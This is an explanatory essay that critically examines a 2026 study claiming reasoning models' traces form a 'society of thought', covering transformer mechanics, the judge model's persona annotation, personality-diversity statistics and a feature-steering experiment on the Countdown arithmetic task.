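# Whether reasoning models contain separate verifier and ideator agents or run one continuous computation

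## The question and how a reasoning model writes its text

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers usually make one by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of text that led to correct answers more likely. The trace often reads more like a discussion than a proof. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of traces from the model DeepSeek-R1, found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark where the model revises something it has already written.

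In January 2026, Kim, Lai and colleagues from Google and the University of Chicago described such traces as a "society of thought" in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They had a judge model, a second language model that labels text, divide each trace among "perspectives" with their own personality and expertise. The perspectives included a "critical verifier" in a chemistry problem and a "creative ideator" in a writing task. These names could refer to separate agents inside the network, to ways of working that one network moves between, or only to the style of the text.

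In the writing task, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." In its trace, it lists synonyms, tries several versions and reaches "I cast my deep-seated hatred into the roaring flames." The next line is "But that adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original," and the model drops the adjective. Much later it returns to "cast", writes that the word can be weaker than "flung", switches to "hurled", and ends with "I hurled my hatred into the flames."

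The judge model identified seven perspectives in all. It assigned the proposal to one, the objection to a "semantic fidelity checker", and the decision to drop the adjective to a third. Two details in the same material give reason to doubt this division. First, DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without the reasoning training, also settled on "hurled" and "flames", but in one short paragraph with no objections, where the judge found a single perspective. Second, after a version that ends in "the blazing fire", DeepSeek-R1's trace continues "Wait, that's not a word", although every word in that version is a real word. So a trace can contain the wording of an objection when there is nothing to object to. One easy rewriting task proves little about hard problems, but it shows why the wording of a trace alone cannot settle whether a model contains separate agents.

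### From one token to the next

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the trace has just reached the full stop after "roaring flames". To produce the next token, the whole network runs once, from its bottom layer to its top. Researchers call this a forward pass.

The pass starts by turning the latest token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in a large model. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Meta's Llama 3 70B. Each layer has two parts: an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at the current position only. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the computations inside neural networks,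 write the step at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. At any layer it equals the starting vector plus everything that the parts below have added.

Attention links an objection to what it objects to. Each attention module contains several heads, and for every token, each head computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the content. The head also computes a query for the current token and compares it with the keys of the tokens so far. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one and adds the weighted mixture of values to the residual stream. To avoid processing the whole text again at each step, the system keeps the keys and values in the KV cache. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in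 LLM Inference* (2026) explains that the vectors in this cache come from the context. The cache is separate from the learned weights and grows with every token.

A language model draws on a large amount of information from earlier positions to predict each token. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), an essay on which entity in a language model, if any, counts as a mind, gives figures for Llama 3 70B. At token 101, the prediction draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens), and each link carries 128 numbers.

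After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one. Kim and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens but leaves room for others. If the draw gives "But", that token joins the text and the same weights run again with "But" as the newest input. The next draw might then give "that". The objection in the example began with one such draw, and a different draw might have led to a different trace.

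In these equations, attention at layer $\ell$ uses the representations of earlier tokens from layer $\ell-1$, so information can move forward along the text and up through the layers, but never down. The top layer's output at one token can reach the bottom of the network only through the token that the sampler drew. The written words are therefore part of the computation. Once "deep-seated" is in the text, later passes can process it from the lowest layer up, which the pass that produced it could not do.

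### What this settles

A reasoning model generates every sentence of its trace with the same set of weights. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks a few sub-networks for each token, but as Beckmann and Butlin point out, all the sub-networks read from and write to the same residual stream.

The standard design also gives no voice a private memory. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which the network's components communicate across layers and positions. Whatever the network stored while it produced the proposal remains in the cache, where the attention heads can access it while the network produces the objection. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes that past tokens' states do not change when later tokens arrive. A supposed verifier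 therefore cannot revise its cache entries between appearances. It could only add entries at new tokens, and those are also accessible at every later token.

Internal signals can also pass from one token to the next, along with the visible text. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that only the transcript and the shared weights connect successive passes. In response, Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment on Anthropic's model Claude. Asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Researchers found an internal signal for "rabbit" at the line break, before the second line had begun, and attention carried that signal forward, which shows that a trace can contain a plan that isn't written in the text.

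Such a plan still does not belong to any one voice. If the same model processes the same transcript from scratch, it rebuilds the same keys and values, apart from small rounding differences. The model's weights derive the hidden content from the text, and that content sits in the shared store of keys and values.

By contrast, in a real multi-agent system such as *Think-Before-Speak* (2026), a framework for simulating group discussions, each agent has its own internal state. This state includes a running description of the agent's reasoning and a number from 0 to 1 for the tension between its own stance and other people's opinions. The system broadcasts only what an agent says in public, which the other agents reason about in the next round. *InnerPond* (2026) uses the same kind of architecture for a person's inner voices, building each voice as an agent the user can talk with.

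A designer could run all of these agents on a single set of weights, and they would still be separate in an important sense, because each would have its own context and cache. Shared weights alone therefore do not rule out several agents. A stronger argument against separate agents is that a reasoning trace also has a single shared context. Deleting one agent's context removes that agent from a multi-agent system and leaves the rest running, but a trace has no separate contexts to delete. Members of the "society of thought" team come close to granting this in a later paper, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). The paper describes "microsocieties" inside reasoning models, but also says that today's models produce "a single conversation".

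### What it leaves open, and the tools for looking

Shared weights can still hold separable functions. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly moves and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and supply stored facts. Researchers have also isolated circuits, small sets of connected components that together produce some behaviour. In a well-known example, two attention heads work together to pick up a pattern from earlier text. The design would allow a circuit that checks ideas and stays inactive while the model generates them.

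The shared cache also leaves room for independent checking, because a head that can reach every earlier token may not use them all. A network could have learned to ignore, while it checks a proposal, most of what it stored while making it. The check would then be somewhat independent, even without a private memory. Measuring whether this happens is hard because most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token, while a proposal and its objection can easily take up dozens. Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens among the open difficulties.

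Most of the evidence comes from a few tools. *Activations* are the numbers a network computes while processing a token. They change from token to token, while the weights stay fixed after training. Researchers often sample activations from the residual stream at one layer.

A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations that goes with a recognisable kind of content, such as expressions of surprise. Researchers describe a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most. Barez and colleagues argue that raising or lowering the feature should also change the model's behaviour. They add that a direction that passes this test may be only one of several ways the network represents the concept.

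A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small additional network, finds such features by rewriting an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Kim and colleagues used a dictionary with 32,768 entries. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether the current sentence proposes an idea or checks one. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, though the network may not use it.

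In *steering*, the experimenter adds a chosen direction to the model's activations during generation and observes how the text changes. Unlike only reading the activations, this can show that a direction affects behaviour, although an effect in one model or task may not carry over to another.

### Three readings of the voices

On the *separate-agents reading*, the personas are distinct parts or lasting states of the network, each with its own information or aims. The model's design already rules out a private context for each persona. A subtler version remains possible, in which some internal state returns whenever the model writes as "the verifier" and carries information or aims that the other states lack.

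On the *shared-modes reading*, one network moves between distinguishable ways of working that share parts and information. Checking and proposing would then have different activations, even though they used many of the same heads and features. Beckmann and Butlin suggest something similar for the characters that chatbots adopt. A network of fixed size can represent more if its personas reuse circuits and differ along only a few directions.

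On the *label reading*, the personas are descriptions that a reader applies afterwards to text in a dialogue style. A judge model instructed to identify speakers will list some. Their number and characters might change with the judge or its instructions, without any corresponding difference in the network.

The shared-modes and label readings can both be true. DeepSeek-R1 may well work differently when it checks a sentence than when it invents one, while the count of seven speakers and the checker's low agreeableness and high neuroticism come from the judge and its personality questionnaire. Evidence that the model checks and proposes differently is therefore not yet evidence that it contains a verifier with a character, and even less that it contains one with aims.

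### Older ideas behind the "society"

The phrase "society of thought" echoes *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky explained intelligence as the interaction of many simple processes. He called these processes agents, but none of them understands anything or has a personality. For Minsky, a critical verifier with expertise and a temperament would still need to be explained in terms of smaller parts, so his theory fits the shared-modes reading better than the idea of separate characters. For the personalities, Kim and colleagues also draw on the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin and the American sociologists George Herbert Mead and Charles Cooley, who saw thought as a conversation that a person has internalized. From Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber they take the view that human reasoning evolved mainly as a social process, through argument between people who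 see things differently. These are theories about people, who learn to argue with others before they argue with themselves. A language model learns from the written record of such arguments, and it could pick up their form with or without the division of labour behind them. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Both descriptions assume that the network simulates a discussion, an assumption that is doubtful on the label reading.

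## How personas are identified in a reasoning trace

In the "society of thought" study, a judge model estimated how many voices each finished reasoning trace contained. Kim and colleagues collected 49,572 traces by giving 8,262 problems to each of six models. The problems came from standard tests of logic, mathematics, graduate-level science and instruction following, and from a set of puzzle stories that includes murder mysteries. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were the reasoning models. The other four were instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests but not to write long traces. The main comparisons pair models that share a base model, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B, so differences within a pair should come mostly from later training.

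The judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It received only the text of each trace, not the reasoning model's activations, so the personas it identified are interpretations of that text.

### What the judge looks for

Part of the judge's work was to count behaviours. Kim and colleagues defined four conversational ones:

- *Question-answering*: the trace poses a question and later answers it.
- *Perspective shift*: the trace moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
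- *Conflict of perspectives*: the trace expresses disagreement or correction, as in "No, actually".
- *Reconciliation*: the trace combines conflicting views into one.

The judge also counted twelve roles that the social psychologist Robert Bales defined in 1950 for studying small groups. They cover asking for and giving information, opinions and suggestions, as well as positive reactions such as agreement and negative ones such as disagreement or tension.

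None of these counts requires more than one speaker. The judge found only one perspective in DeepSeek-V3's short answer to the sentence-rewriting task, but still counted one conflict of perspectives and one reconciliation.

The judge identifies personas using separate instructions. It first decides how many perspectives a trace contains. For each one, it fills in a ten-item personality questionnaire as that perspective would and writes a short description of the perspective's expertise. Finally, it goes through the trace in order and marks where each turn begins and which perspective it belongs to.

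Kim and colleagues published these instructions in their supplement. The signs of a new perspective include words such as "but", "wait" and "actually", corrections, moves between subproblems, and shifts between roles such as calculation and verification. The judge must apply the definition by "treating each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives".

Under these rules, a student who adds up a column of numbers, writes "wait" and adds it again has given evidence of two perspectives. The judge can still find only one perspective in a trace, as it did for both DeepSeek-V3 examples in the supplement. But DeepSeek-R1 often writes "wait" when it revises something, so the definition makes a high count likely for this model, whether or not the text suggests different people. The instructions for marking turns also cover "moderator interjections" and time warnings, which belong to human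 debates and not to a model's trace.

### The critical verifier in the chemistry trace

The study's two best-known personas, the critical verifier and the creative ideator, come from different traces. The verifier is one of five perspectives in a chemistry trace, and the ideator is one of seven in the trace about rewriting a sentence. Descriptions of the two working on the same problem combine these examples.

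The chemistry problem asks how many chemically distinct hydrogen atoms the product of a four-step synthesis contains. The judge gave the five perspectives these personality scores, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Perspective | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner/executor | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Associative expert | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
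| Visualizer/builder | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Critical verifier | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pragmatist/strategist | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

At one point the associative expert recalls that a certain benzene compound reacts with sodium iodide to form o-xylylene, a short-lived reactive molecule. The verifier checks whether this applies to the problem. It objects that the starting material is not a benzene compound, then argues that the material could form o-xylylene anyway.

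Many of the verifier's other passages contain no check of this kind. Of the 15 passages that the judge assigned to the verifier in the published annotation, eight open with "But", and no other perspective has a passage that does. Some only add a fact, such as "But with two equivalents, likely two additions." The planner ends by noting that the starting material is "not aromatic", meaning that it lacks the special bonding of benzene, and the verifier's first passage begins with the same observation. The judge placed a boundary between the two statements and counted a disagreement.

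Kim and colleagues also used a separate prompt to have the judge count acts of verification, and it counted one across the verifier's 15 passages. The count may be low partly because the prompt defines verification as an explicit check of a result against the target, which suits arithmetic puzzles better than chemistry. Even so, the persona seems to have been named a verifier in good part because of the conjunctions in its passages.

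### The creative ideator in the rewriting trace

In the rewriting trace, the judge describes the creative ideator as the source of stylistic alternatives, but its division of the text into perspectives does not separate proposing from checking. The model's final choice, "I hurled my hatred into the flames," first appears under the same perspective as the removal of the adjective "deep-seated", the remark "Wait, that's not a word" and the announcement of the final decision. Proposed wordings also appear under at least three other perspectives, and objections under at least three others.

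The annotation also contains errors. The judge scored several candidate sentences, among them "I hurled my hatred into the fiery blaze," as antagonism, Bales's role for hostility towards another member of the group, but the hatred comes from the sentence that the model had to rewrite. Later, a long passage appears twice, first split among several perspectives and then as one block under a single perspective. The judge identifies each turn by copying its first ten words, and two turns in this trace open with the same ten, so the passage was probably duplicated because the second turn was placed at the position of the first.

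In DeepSeek-V3's answer to the same task, the judge identified a single perspective, which it described as generating alternative phrasings, critically evaluating redundancy and combining the results into a revised sentence. It divided roughly the same jobs among seven perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's trace. The judge seems to assign all of these jobs to one perspective when a text has no interruptions.

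### From personality scores to "diversity"

The questionnaire is the BFI-10, a short form of a standard personality test, with two items for each of five traits. For agreeableness, the items are "is generally trusting" and "tends to find fault with others", with the second one scored in reverse. Kim and colleagues then measure how much the voices in a trace differ on trait $j$ by the standard deviation of their scores:

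$$P_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(v_{ij}-\bar{v}_j\right)^2}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of voices in the trace, $v_{ij}$ is the score of voice $i$ on trait $j$, and $\bar{v}_j$ is the mean score across voices. In the chemistry trace, the agreeableness scores are 4, 4, 3, 1 and 3. Their mean is 3 and the squared differences from it add up to 6, so $P_j$ is $\sqrt{6/5}$, or about 1.10. Without the critical verifier's score of 1, $P_j$ would be 0.5.

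Calculated this way, the personality scores depend closely on how the judge first divides the trace into voices. If the judge separates out a voice because it objects, the judge will almost certainly rate that voice as tending to "find fault with others", which raises agreeableness diversity. If the judge finds only one voice, diversity is zero by definition. Kim and colleagues control for the number of voices when they compare models, which removes some of this dependence but not the link between objections and low agreeableness.

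| Difference in personality diversity | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.103 | 0.253 |
| Agreeableness | 0.297 | 0.490 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.291 | −0.402 |
| Neuroticism | 0.567 | 0.825 |
| Openness | 0.110 | 0.268 |

Neuroticism shows the largest difference, and its two items measure how well someone handles stress and how easily they get nervous. Reasoning traces contain many expressions of doubt. The judge counted an average of 3.82 signs of tension per trace in DeepSeek-R1, against 0.14 in DeepSeek-V3. In the chemistry trace, the perspective that struggles to picture the molecule received the maximum neuroticism score of 5.0. A text that is confident in some places and unsure in others tends to get varied neuroticism scores, whoever wrote it.

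Kim and colleagues point out that the pattern matches research on human teams, in which variety in extraversion and neuroticism tends to help and variety in conscientiousness tends to hurt. But the low variety in conscientiousness may arise simply because nearly every passage of a trace is work on the problem, which makes nearly every voice look hard-working.

The study measures expertise in a similar way. An embedding model turns the judge's description of each voice into a vector, so that similar descriptions lie close together. Expertise diversity depends on how far the vectors lie from their average. It was 0.179 higher in DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3, and 0.250 higher in QwQ-32B than in Qwen-2.5-32B.

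### How the models compare

Reasoning models write longer traces, and a longer text has room for more of everything. To allow for this, Kim and colleagues estimated a regression for each behaviour:

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_{m}\beta_m\,\mathrm{Model}_{m,ij} + \gamma\log(\mathrm{Len}_{ij}) + \alpha + \mu_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

$Y_{ij}$ is 1 if trace $j$ on problem $i$ shows the behaviour more than once, and 0 otherwise. The term $\mu_i$ is a fixed effect for each problem. It absorbs everything about the problem itself, such as its topic and difficulty, so that the regression compares models on the same problem. $\mathrm{Len}_{ij}$ is the number of words in the trace. Each coefficient $\beta_m$ then gives the difference from the comparison model in the probability of seeing the behaviour more than once. In percentage points, the results are:

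| Behaviour or role | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Perspective shift | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 1.2 (not significant) | 29.3 |
| Reconciliation | 19.1 | 34.4 |
| Asking | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| Giving | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Negative reactions | 16.2 | 45.0 |
| Positive reactions | 27.8 | 31.2 |

Most of these differences are large, which makes it hard to dismiss the dialogue style as a by-product of length. However, the length control assumes a linear relation with the logarithm of the word count, which matters if the instruction-tuned models rarely produce very long traces.

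The row on conflict of perspectives matters most for the idea of an internal debate. DeepSeek-R1 averages 3.19 conflicts per trace and DeepSeek-V3 averages 1.50. But the difference almost disappears ($p = 0.127$) in the regression, which adjusts for length and records only whether a trace has more than one conflict. Negative reactions, which include disagreement, do differ between the two models. So the evidence that DeepSeek-R1's traces contain more internal argument than DeepSeek-V3's at the same length depends on which count one uses. For QwQ-32B, both counts give the same result.

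Kim and colleagues also examined whether these behaviours are associated with correct answers. They used a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions, to split the reasoning models' accuracy advantage into parts. They attribute 7 of the 26 percentage points to the direct effect of conversational behaviours and roles.

The coefficients in their supplement show where the 0.07 comes from. Each extra positive reaction goes with accuracy about 2 points higher, each extra case of question-answering with accuracy about 0.9 points higher, and each extra perspective shift or conflict with accuracy about 0.6 points lower. Multiplying these figures by how much more often DeepSeek-R1 shows each behaviour gives contributions of about 0.08 from positive reactions, 0.04 from question-answering, and −0.04 from shifts and conflicts together.

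The positive reactions are mostly agreement, such as "Yes, that makes sense." A model may write this because it has just found a correct step, in which case the agreement results from success rather than causing it. The sizes of the other parts are also unclear. The parts reported in the text add up to 0.14, not 0.26. The advantage that bypasses all the measured behaviours is 0.06 in the text and 0.253 in the supplementary table. These numbers offer little support for the view that conflict between voices makes the models accurate.

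### Testing the judge on human debates

Kim and colleagues tested whether the judge can recognise speakers by using 1,196 debates from the Intelligence Squared series, each with two to eight participants. They removed the speakers' names and joined the speeches into one block of text. The judge's estimate of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true number. The judge assigned 82% of the words to the right person in debates with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. The average accuracy is 73% when weighted by the number of voices the judge found in the models' traces.

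This is a good result for a hard task, but every text in the test had at least two authors, so the test cannot show how often the judge finds several voices in a text by one person. The rank correlation also cannot show whether the judge consistently counts too many speakers, because it would have been the same if the judge had added two imaginary speakers to every debate.

Debaters also have their own knowledge and habits of speech, defend opposite sides, and address each other, but the voices in a trace need not have these traits. Kim and colleagues report no control in which the judge reads a text by one author who argues with himself or herself, such as an essay that raises objections to its own thesis or a mathematician's notes with several false starts. If the judge found five characters in those notes, we could learn little about DeepSeek-R1 from the five it found in the chemistry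 trace.

The behaviour counts were checked against a human rater. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.864 for conflicts, 0.737 for perspective shifts, 0.664 for reconciliations and 0.634 for question-answering. Agreement with a second judge model, GPT-5.2, was higher on all four and averaged 0.855. These checks make the behaviour counts more credible, but they do not cover the number of perspectives or their personalities.

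In a further check, Kim and colleagues fed finished traces into Llama-3.1-8B, a small instruction-tuned model, and used a sparse autoencoder to examine its activations. They report that DeepSeek-R1's traces activate a wider range of personality-related and expertise-related features than traces from instruction-tuned models do. These features show how Llama processes the text when it reads it. They confirm the judge's finding that the traces are varied, but they do not show what DeepSeek-R1 computed when it wrote them.

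### The case for the label reading

On the label reading, DeepSeek-R1's traces do contain more questions, corrections and changes of approach than DeepSeek-V3's, but the judge adds the personas. A supporter of this reading can accept every difference in behaviour between the models and still deny that any of them belongs to a character.

The best argument for treating a trace as one continuous computation is that other schemes classify the same kind of text without personas. In the same study, Kim and colleagues also had the judge count four habits taken from earlier work by Gandhi and colleagues: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and reasoning backwards from the goal. A single problem-solver does all of these. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* divides the model's traces into successive stages: defining the problem, a first full attempt, rounds of reconsideration and a final decision.

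Bloom's taxonomy, from education research, is another way to label the steps in a trace. It classifies mental tasks as remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating, and it would fit the chemistry trace about as well as the personas do. The associative expert's steps would count as remembering, the planner's as applying, the verifier's as evaluating and the builder's as creating. But one student can move through all six categories in an exam, so being able to label steps this way does not by itself show that separate agents produced them.

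Dividing a trace among personas is a stronger claim than these alternatives, because it implies that the verifier that appears early in the trace is the same one that returns later, with the same temperament and expertise. The study cannot test this. The judge fills in one questionnaire per perspective for the whole trace, so each persona has a stable character only because it gets a single set of scores. Scoring each passage separately, without telling the judge which persona it belongs to, would show whether the verifier's passages have anything in common besides their opening words.

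Bales's roles provide a smaller piece of evidence. Two of the twelve describe how one group member treats another's standing: solidarity, which raises it, and antagonism, which lowers it. Both average 0.00 per trace in DeepSeek-R1 and in QwQ-32B. The traces are full of agreement, disagreement and doubt, which one person can direct at an idea, but they almost never contain solidarity or antagonism, which need a second person as their object. This is what we would expect if the label reading were correct, but it is far from proof, because a polite group might produce the same result.

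Kim and colleagues argue that the conversational behaviours are more than a matter of style because they are more common on harder problems. Traces on the main set of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, contain about 6 conflicts on average, compared with 0.5 in traces on simple true-or-false expressions. There would be little reason to expect this increase with difficulty if the dialogue were only stylistic.

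The trend has exceptions. Traces on a set of logical deduction tasks average 3.12 conflicts, although the set has the lowest difficulty rating, 1.08 out of 7. Traces on a much harder set about logical fallacies, rated 4.15, average 2.05. The counts are also not adjusted for trace length. More importantly, the trend does not favour several agents over one, because a single problem-solver would also make and correct more mistakes on hard problems. It does count against the idea that the wording has no function.

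In *Import AI 444*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, Clark (2026) combined the study with other findings to reach the much bolder conclusion that models must simulate a world to solve hard problems, "even including representations of other perspectives or other minds". The trace analysis does not show that they must. Showing this would take evidence that models fail on hard problems when they work without different perspectives, which a count of perspectives in finished traces cannot provide. A model could also represent other minds, as it must to follow a murder mystery, without using those representations to do its own reasoning.

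### Whether the trace records how the model decided

Even if the text could be divided perfectly into voices, the written debate may not record the process that produced the answer. A model can make a decision before any text expresses it, as when Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit" before writing the line.

DeepSeek-V3's answer to the rewriting task, by contrast, describes a process that the text does not contain. The model writes that it considered synonyms and, "after evaluating these options", chose "hurled", but no evaluation precedes this sentence. The text would look the same whether the model compared the options during the forward passes that produced the paragraph or only wrote what people usually write when they explain a choice.

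DeepSeek-R1's trace contains its options but doesn't reliably indicate which one is final. The words "Final choice" introduce "I cast my hatred into the blazing inferno", which the model then abandons. The eventual answer first appears about halfway through, with the reasoning that "hurled" is a strong synonym for "flung" and that "flames" avoids the repetition in "burning fire". The model then tries several other versions, returns to this sentence, switches to one with "cast", and finally goes back to the "hurled" sentence.

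One can read this as a debate that tested the model's early answer and confirmed it. It is also possible that the second half of the trace had no effect on the answer. A researcher could test this by cutting the trace at different points and making the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same from the midpoint onwards, the later objections did not affect it. The annotation alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the judge labels what a passage appears to do, not whether it affects the answer.

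### What the authors claim

Kim and colleagues define a society of thought as "text generation that simulates social exchange among multiple perspectives". This definition describes the text and does not claim that the model contains separate agents, though the names of the personas suggest it. They take no position on whether the trace reflects a simulated group or a single mind simulating one, and they doubt that the distinction is clear.

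The abstract's wording varies in strength between versions. In the preprint, submitted on 15 January 2026, Kim and colleagues refer to "multi-agent-like interactions". The version on Google's research site refers to the simulation of "multi-agent interactions", without the "like". The shorter abstract listed by ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, keeps "multi-agent-like" and still mentions perspectives with distinct personalities and expertise, but makes one claim narrower. The January abstract reports that training on dialogues speeds up later learning compared with both untreated base models and models trained on monologues, while the ICML abstract mentions only the comparison with base models.

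Kim and colleagues argue that the social structure of the traces "does not appear to be merely stylistic". They cite its link with difficulty and an experiment in which they amplified a single feature, number 30939, inside a smaller model and measured how its reasoning changed.

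## What happens when a conversational feature is amplified

Kim and colleagues strengthened feature 30939 in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle doubled. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened on the model themselves, but it is harder to determine exactly what the intervention changed.

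### Choosing feature 30939

The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder applied to the residual stream at layer 15, near the middle of the network. The autoencoder learned its 32,768 features from SlimPajama, a large, general text dataset that includes conversations.

For each feature, Kim and colleagues collected about 50 passages in which it activates. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated each passage on a scale from "clearly a single-person thought" to "clearly a conversation or a response to someone". A feature's conversation ratio is the share of its passages rated as conversational. The researchers kept features with a ratio above 50% that also tend to activate within the first four tokens of a sentence.

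They picked 30939 from these candidates by hand. It activates on words like "Oh!" in dialogue, and a larger judge model summarised it as a marker of "surprise, realization, or acknowledgment". Its conversation ratio is 65.7%, higher than about 99% of the other features, and it is active on only 0.016% of tokens. They preferred it because research on human conversation links expressions of surprise to a shift between contrasting perspectives. So the experiment started from the assumption, based on studies of people, that this feature is connected to "perspectives".

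To steer the model, they changed the layer-15 activations each time it generated a token:

$$h'_t = h_t + s \cdot d_{30939}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the residual stream at token $t$, and $d_{30939}$ is the feature's decoder vector, the direction the SAE uses to write the feature back into an activation. The strength $s$ pushes the activations towards the feature when it is positive and away from it when it is negative.

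Steering amplifies the feature at every token, including the digits of a sum, although the feature is normally inactive on almost all tokens. It therefore holds the model in a state that ordinary text would rarely, if ever, produce, rather than recreating a moment of surprise.

### Results on the Countdown task

In the Countdown task, the model has to reach a target number by combining a set of numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number only once. For example, it can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A solution can take many attempts to find but only a few seconds to check.

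Kim and colleagues ran 1,024 of these problems at each strength:

| Steering strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| −10 | 23.8% |
| 0 | 27.1% |
| +10 | 54.8% |

At +10 the model solved about 280 more problems than it did without steering, which is far too many to be due to chance. The researchers also tried −15 and +15, but accuracy fell at both, and they dropped these strengths as excessive.

Steering towards the feature added 27.7 percentage points, while steering away from it subtracted only 3.3. The small loss suggests that the unsteered model made little use of the feature on this task, since we would expect a larger loss if its ordinary problem-solving depended heavily on it.

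The judge model counted how often each behaviour appeared in the traces. The table gives the change in the average count per trace, compared with no steering:

| Behaviour | Strength +10 | Strength −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | +2.20 | −0.83 |
| Perspective shift | +1.16 | −0.97 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.06 | −1.35 |
| Reconciliation | +0.42 | −0.05 |
| Verification | +5.82 | −2.30 |
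| Backtracking | +0.88 | −1.14 |
| Setting subgoals | +0.62 | −0.17 |
| Reasoning backwards | +0.81 | −0.35 |

The figures at the top, for the four conversational behaviours, are adjusted for trace length. The others come from paired comparisons on the same problems and are not adjusted, so part of the large rise in verification may just reflect longer traces.

In one published example, the model has to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it gets to 52.6 and writes that this is still not 75. It then introduces 1.5 and 3, which are not among the given numbers, and submits an expression that equals 127.6. With steering at −10, it miscopies 52 as 54 and submits an expression that equals 100.

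At +10 the trace is many times longer. It opens with "Okay, so I have this problem" and works through one combination after another. In the published part, eight sentences begin with "Wait". The model eventually finds that (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 100 − 25 = 75, and it checks the result before answering.

In this example, the unsteered trace is a single short paragraph, while the steered trace resembles the long, hesitant text that DeepSeek-R1 usually writes. Steering may have pushed the model back into the style it had learned from DeepSeek-R1. If so, the model was mostly skipping its reasoning when it scored 27.1%, and it is less surprising that steering doubled its accuracy. One example cannot establish this, but comparing trace lengths at the three steering strengths would show how typical this example is.

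### A debate or a longer search

Kim and colleagues conclude that "conversational dynamics" drive the improvement. On their account, the feature helps the model explore possible solutions more effectively and supports useful habits such as verification.

A simpler explanation doesn't require a second perspective. A marker of surprise interrupts the current line of work, and the most likely thing to follow "Wait" in a maths trace is another attempt. More attempts give the model more chances to find the answer, and in Countdown it can easily recognise a correct one.

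If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 27.1%, two attempts would solve 46.9% of problems and three would solve 61.3%. Roughly one or two extra attempts would therefore be enough to reach the steered accuracy of 54.8%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that fails a problem once will probably fail it again, so the true number would be higher. But the steered traces contain almost six extra verifications on average, well above this estimate.

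The rise in conversational behaviours doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the judge's categories also cover repeated attempts at a problem. The judge's instructions list "Let's try X...? This gives us Y" as an example of question-answering. Elsewhere in the study, a different model working on a Countdown puzzle writes "Let's try another approach", computes a sum and writes that the result is not 14. For this one failed attempt, the judge counted a question with its answer, a perspective shift, a conflict of perspectives, a verification and a case of backtracking. A model that only made more attempts would therefore score higher on all five.

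The LessWrong forum post *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* summarises the finding as a single feature that increases both dialogue and reasoning ability. That is a fair description of the data, but it fits two causal explanations. The feature could produce dialogue, which then improves the reasoning, or it could produce longer searches, which improve accuracy and happen to read like dialogue.

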